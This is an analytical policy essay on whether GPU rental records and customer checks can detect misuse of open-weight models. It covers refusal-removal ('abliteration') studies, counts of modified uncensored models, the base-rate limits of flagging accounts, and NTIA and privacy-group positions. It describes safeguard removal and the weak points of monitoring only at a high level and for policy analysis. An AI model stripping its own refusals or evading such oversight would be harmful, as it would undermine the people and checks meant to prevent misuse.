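Some model licences are stricter than the law. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares how well refusal removal works on newer and older models. The Apache-2.0 licence allows people to share models modified in this way, and Mistral's research licence allows it for research only. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", so the researchers withheld their versions of Gemma-2-27B. They put their versions of OLMo-2-32B behind an access request that Hugging Face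 approves automatically, because they had found no public version by anyone else. Breaking a licence may make someone answerable to the developer, but it isn't in itself a reason for the police to investigate. More of this work may breach licences, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing unrestricted ones.

The study modified ten models. If the researchers had rented GPUs, they would have looked more suspicious to a provider than a fraudster who modified one model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff also removed its refusals to find out how dangerous the modified model would be.

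Hobbyists account for much of the rest. 10a Labs found that 61 percent of the accounts publishing modified models had published only one. It also sorted 1,643 public programs that use such models. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. Erotic role play or stories accounted for 92 programs. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious class is broad and includes programs for content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails" as well as tools for hacking and fraud. The AI model that did the sorting could read each program's description, which a company renting out bare machines does not have, and it still could not determine the purpose of three in four.

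### Screening a million accounts

The numbers in this example are also invented. A million accounts rent GPUs from covered providers, and 100 of them belong to people who modify or run models to harm others. The providers' flag marks 50 of those 100 accounts and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 accounts. An official who picked a flagged account at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a customer who intends harm.

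A flag that clears 99 percent of innocent customers would still mark mostly innocent accounts, because innocent customers here outnumber ill-intentioned ones by 9,999 to one. Even if the flag marked all 100 ill-intentioned accounts, about 99 in every 100 flagged accounts would be innocent. If there were 1,000 ill-intentioned accounts instead of 100, and the flag caught half of them, about one flagged account in 21 would be ill-intentioned.

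For half the flagged accounts to be true cases, the flag could wrongly mark only about one in 20,000 innocent accounts. No existing tool is nearly that accurate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training, which would mean about 30,600 wrongly marked accounts in this example, even before anyone checked what the training was for.

Six people could review 10,000 accounts for a government in about a year, at an hour per account. But a reviewer would typically have only a name, a payment card and a charge for a few GPU-hours. To learn more, the reviewer would have to question the customer or search the machine, which the provider would probably have wiped and rented to someone else by then. Nearly everyone questioned would be innocent, and some would be safety researchers.

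### One suspect

The same flag is much more useful when investigators already suspect someone. Suppose they think an account holder is 10 percent likely to be an offender, perhaps because a victim saved some messages. The odds are then 1 to 9. The flag marks 50 percent of offenders and 1 percent of innocent people, so a flag on this account multiplies the odds by 50. They become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 percent. In the screening example, the flag only raised the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

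This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the flag is independent of whatever first raised suspicion. If investigators suspected someone because he had downloaded a modified model, and the provider's flag responds to the same download, they would count the same fact twice. The second is that the 1 percent error rate applies to people like the suspect. That rate might be right for GPU customers in general but far too low for AI hobbyists, who often fine-tune models. If the flag wrongly marked 20 percent of hobbyists, it would raise the probability of misuse by a hobbyist suspect from 10 percent to only about 22 percent.

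### When no provider flags anything

Finding no flag in a suspect's rental records is weak evidence of innocence. If 30 percent of harmful work takes place on covered providers and those providers flag half of it, 15 percent of cases leave a flag. If investigators thought a suspect was 10 percent likely to be an offender, finding no flag would lower that estimate only to about 9 percent.

The same problem affects conclusions about the country as a whole. If a government found no flagged cases in a year, there might be very little misuse, or people might be doing it on computers at home. The government would need other evidence to tell which.

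### Using the records to decide about open weights

Records could inform a decision on restricting open-weight models by helping officials count cases, confirm suspected ones or measure trends.

A count of confirmed cases would be a minimum, and any estimate of the total would depend on an assumption nobody can check about the share of cases that flags catch. Suppose investigators confirm 15 cases through flags. If flags catch 15 percent of all cases, the total is about 100. But the middle estimate of the share of users visible under the 2024 proposal was 2.4 percent. If providers flagged half of those users, they would catch 1.2 percent of cases, and the total would be about 1,250. A government might consider restrictions unnecessary at 100 cases and urgent at 1,250.

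Rental records are most useful for confirming a suspected case of misuse, but one confirmed case is weak evidence of whether publishing the model was a mistake. NTIA's test for restrictions concerned a model's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to what people could already do without it. A rental record might help prove that a fraudster used a modified model, but it would not show whether a closed model, a search engine or a template bought from another criminal would have worked as well.

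Trends in rental records are hard to interpret because the share of misuse that the records capture can change. Suppose harmful use grows from 100 cases to 150 while better home computers reduce the share on covered providers from 30 percent to 20 percent. The providers would host 30 cases in both years, so their records would show no change. The records could also show a rise only because providers got better at detecting misuse.

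### What officials have said about monitoring

NTIA's 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended active monitoring but acknowledged that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond effectively to them. It proposed that officials keep a list of specific risks, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as a model's capabilities, and others would be social, such as how widely people had adopted a system.

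NTIA gave particular weight to leading indicators, which warn of abilities that open-weight models will gain. One is the performance of the best closed models. NTIA called the time an open model takes to match a closed model's new ability the "policymaking runway". Epoch AI estimates that this runway has averaged about four months since January 2026. Rental records come too late to serve as leading indicators.

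An appendix to the NTIA report gives an example of how officials might decide on restrictions, using the risk that AI could help more people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise someone would need to make the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult, and where the materials are available, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. Evaluators would answer both questions by testing models and consulting experts. Under the appendix's grid of suggested responses, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a supplier that has no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. The example does not use records of who used a model, which suggests that officials could decide on restrictions without them, at least for weapons.

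Since then, officials have paid more attention to closed models and Chinese ones. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the administration's voluntary review applies only to closed American models with leading hacking abilities. The review could still provide the early warning that NTIA wanted, because tests of closed models indicate what open ones may soon be able to do. NIST's assessment of Kimi K3 is a more direct form of monitoring, but it happened only after the model was available.

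In July 2026 the White House favoured banning particular Chinese open models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Officials could choose which models to ban based on each model's origin and test results. The disclosure requirement they were considering in November would show which businesses used Chinese models but would probably not cover individuals.

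The government has come closer to overseeing individual customers with closed models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI agreed in June to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. It also describes businesses turning to open models because access to closed ones had become unreliable. If so, checks on closed models may have moved some use to open models, where the government sees less of it.

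### The dispute over customer checks

Cloud and hosting companies mostly opposed the Commerce Department's proposal when it asked for comments in 2024. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024), from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, argued that none of the department's evidence showed that customer identification would reduce abuse. It cited the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which had concluded in September 2023 that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure and could cause friction with allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and promote good practice in detecting abuse. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) preferred voluntary partnerships between companies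 and government.

The objection about evidence is strong, since Commerce had no data on how many attacks used rented infrastructure. But critics had no trial showing that identification fails, and the advisory committee's members came from the industry that would have to do the checks. The abuse detection these companies preferred is also poorly suited to open-weight models, since modifying one seldom looks suspicious.

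The i2Coalition also criticized Commerce's cost estimates. Banks in a 2022 survey reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days, while Commerce had assumed $39 and 20 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a full review of a bank's client covers much more than a name and address. Even Commerce's figure is high for this purpose, since checking all million accounts in the screening example would cost $39 million, or $390,000 for each of the 100 ill-intentioned customers. At $500 a check, the cost would be $5 million for each of them. The checks might also deter hackers and help solve other crimes, so the whole cost shouldn't be attributed to AI misuse.

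Privacy groups objected more to the method than to the aim. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the reports on AI training runs would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before a provider hands over customer records. CDT also considered keeping records on every foreign customer for two years disproportionate, though not illegal, and expected the files to attract hackers. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) warned that governments would also order companies to hand the files over.

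CDT also worried that providers might demand passports or green cards from Americans and keep copies, because foreign visitors can get driving licences, so a licence does not prove that someone is a US person. It wanted providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them.

Egan and Heim, who support compute checks, answer part of this objection by arguing that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, so limits based on usage need not sacrifice privacy. That is true of usage totals, but providers don't already have customers' passports, which matter more for identifying a person who rents one GPU. The privacy groups also have a weaker case against letting investigators look up a particular customer, since CDT notes that investigators can already subpoena subscriber details in a criminal case, though they may need a court order for logs of internet addresses.

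The strongest advocates of customer checks want them for reasons that have little to do with modified models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a worldwide system that could halt very large training runs and that includes checks on people who buy computing power. They contrast their approach with oversight after a model's release. Their proposal is therefore compatible with the criticism that customer checks would miss small users.

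Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training have become incomplete, because people can now gain much of a model's ability from how they run it. The same cloud companies could check how customers run models, but they would face enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, and monitoring each request intrudes on users more than monitoring a training run does. Ansari also reports the argument that rules focused on the largest cloud companies would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

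Supporters of open models mainly point to the lack of evidence of harm. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, highlighted NTIA's findings that open models bring wide benefits and that the evidence did not justify restricting them. In 2026 many large technology companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it. The Decoder notes that most of the companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

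The lack of evidence of misuse matters less if nobody can collect it. If 85 percent of cases would leave no flag, we would expect few recorded cases whether misuse is rare or fairly common. The gap in the records isn't evidence of hidden harm either, so it doesn't support the case against open weights. Supporters of open weights can also fairly reply that serious harm leaves other traces, such as victims, bank losses and bodies, and that police would find some of these without rental records. This reply is stronger for fraud and violence than for preparations that never lead to harm.

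### Changes that might help

The most useful change would probably be to place duties on hosted fine-tuning services. The law could require them to test how reliably each model refuses harmful requests before and after training, and to keep the customer's record for longer if refusals had collapsed. Generating 500 answers of 500 tokens each, or 250,000 tokens in total, would cost well under a dollar at typical prices for a mid-sized model. Staff time to examine the results would cost more. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the customer does not intend it, as Qi and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that 10a Labs cites, so many of the models that failed the test would belong to firms that had done nothing unusual.

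NTIA's list of possible responses includes a similar measure, security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological data. Heim and colleagues point to a precedent in laws that require providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. Providers can detect known images by comparing files with a list, but nobody has a comparable list of harmful training examples.

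*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that hosted services could limit the effect on privacy by keeping and inspecting logs only when a high-precision automated check indicates a particular kind of misuse. Ansari finds that commercial technology exists for 15 of 20 ways of overseeing the use of models, but that it is ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very capable. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, but a platform can keep its own controls outside it. These would not affect customers who moved to a bare GPU for a few dollars or downloaded a model that someone else had already modified, so the duty would mostly identify the less determined customers.

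Aggregate statistics would cost less in privacy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes twice-yearly reports in which cloud providers would give BIS or accredited auditors the total computing of each customer, calculated as

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

A GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 30 percent of that rate for 14,000 seconds, performs 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same number as the 70-billion-parameter fine-tune calculated earlier. This customer would be one small entry among a great many in such a report. The reporting is meant to enforce limits on restricted customers, and according to the proposal, providers would probably have to share information because an evader could split the work between them.

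Reports for studying trends would not need customers' names. Providers could give the number of accounts, the GPU-hours sold in small rentals and the estimated share of those hours spent on training. They already hold the billing data, so the main burdens would be running a classifier to estimate the training share and protecting commercial secrets. An agency could protect those secrets by publishing only industry totals. Leaving out names would also avoid much of CDT's legal objection. The figures would show how much small-scale training was happening, but not how much of it was harmful.

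Much of this information is already public for models on hosting sites. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs counted about 30 new programs using such models per month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 by late 2025. That increase began in mid-2025, several months before a free tool made modifying models easy. 10a Labs links it to a service that made modified models simple to install, which GPU billing records would not have revealed.

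A government could improve these counts cheaply by asking hosting sites to estimate how many separate users are behind their download totals, but the counts would still have considerable errors. About 30 percent of 10a Labs' search results were irrelevant, according to its own unchecked classifier, and its counts leave out private copies and Chinese hosting sites.

Providers could also watch for unusually heavy inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives the example of using AI to find software vulnerabilities, which may take far more computing than ordinary use. But according to the paper, this pattern probably would not be, or stay, unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. Legitimate security teams do the same work, so a provider would again need a second reason for suspicion.

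Investigators could get better at looking up a customer's records without providers having to collect more information on everyone. The Stored Communications Act already lets investigators require a provider to preserve its existing records on an account for 90 days, renewable once, while they obtain a subpoena or court order. A preservation request places little burden on the provider and affects only one customer. These requests would be more useful if foreign companies answered as quickly as American ones, but that would require agreements between governments. They also cover only records the provider already has, so if it asked for only an email address at signup, that address is most of what it has to preserve.
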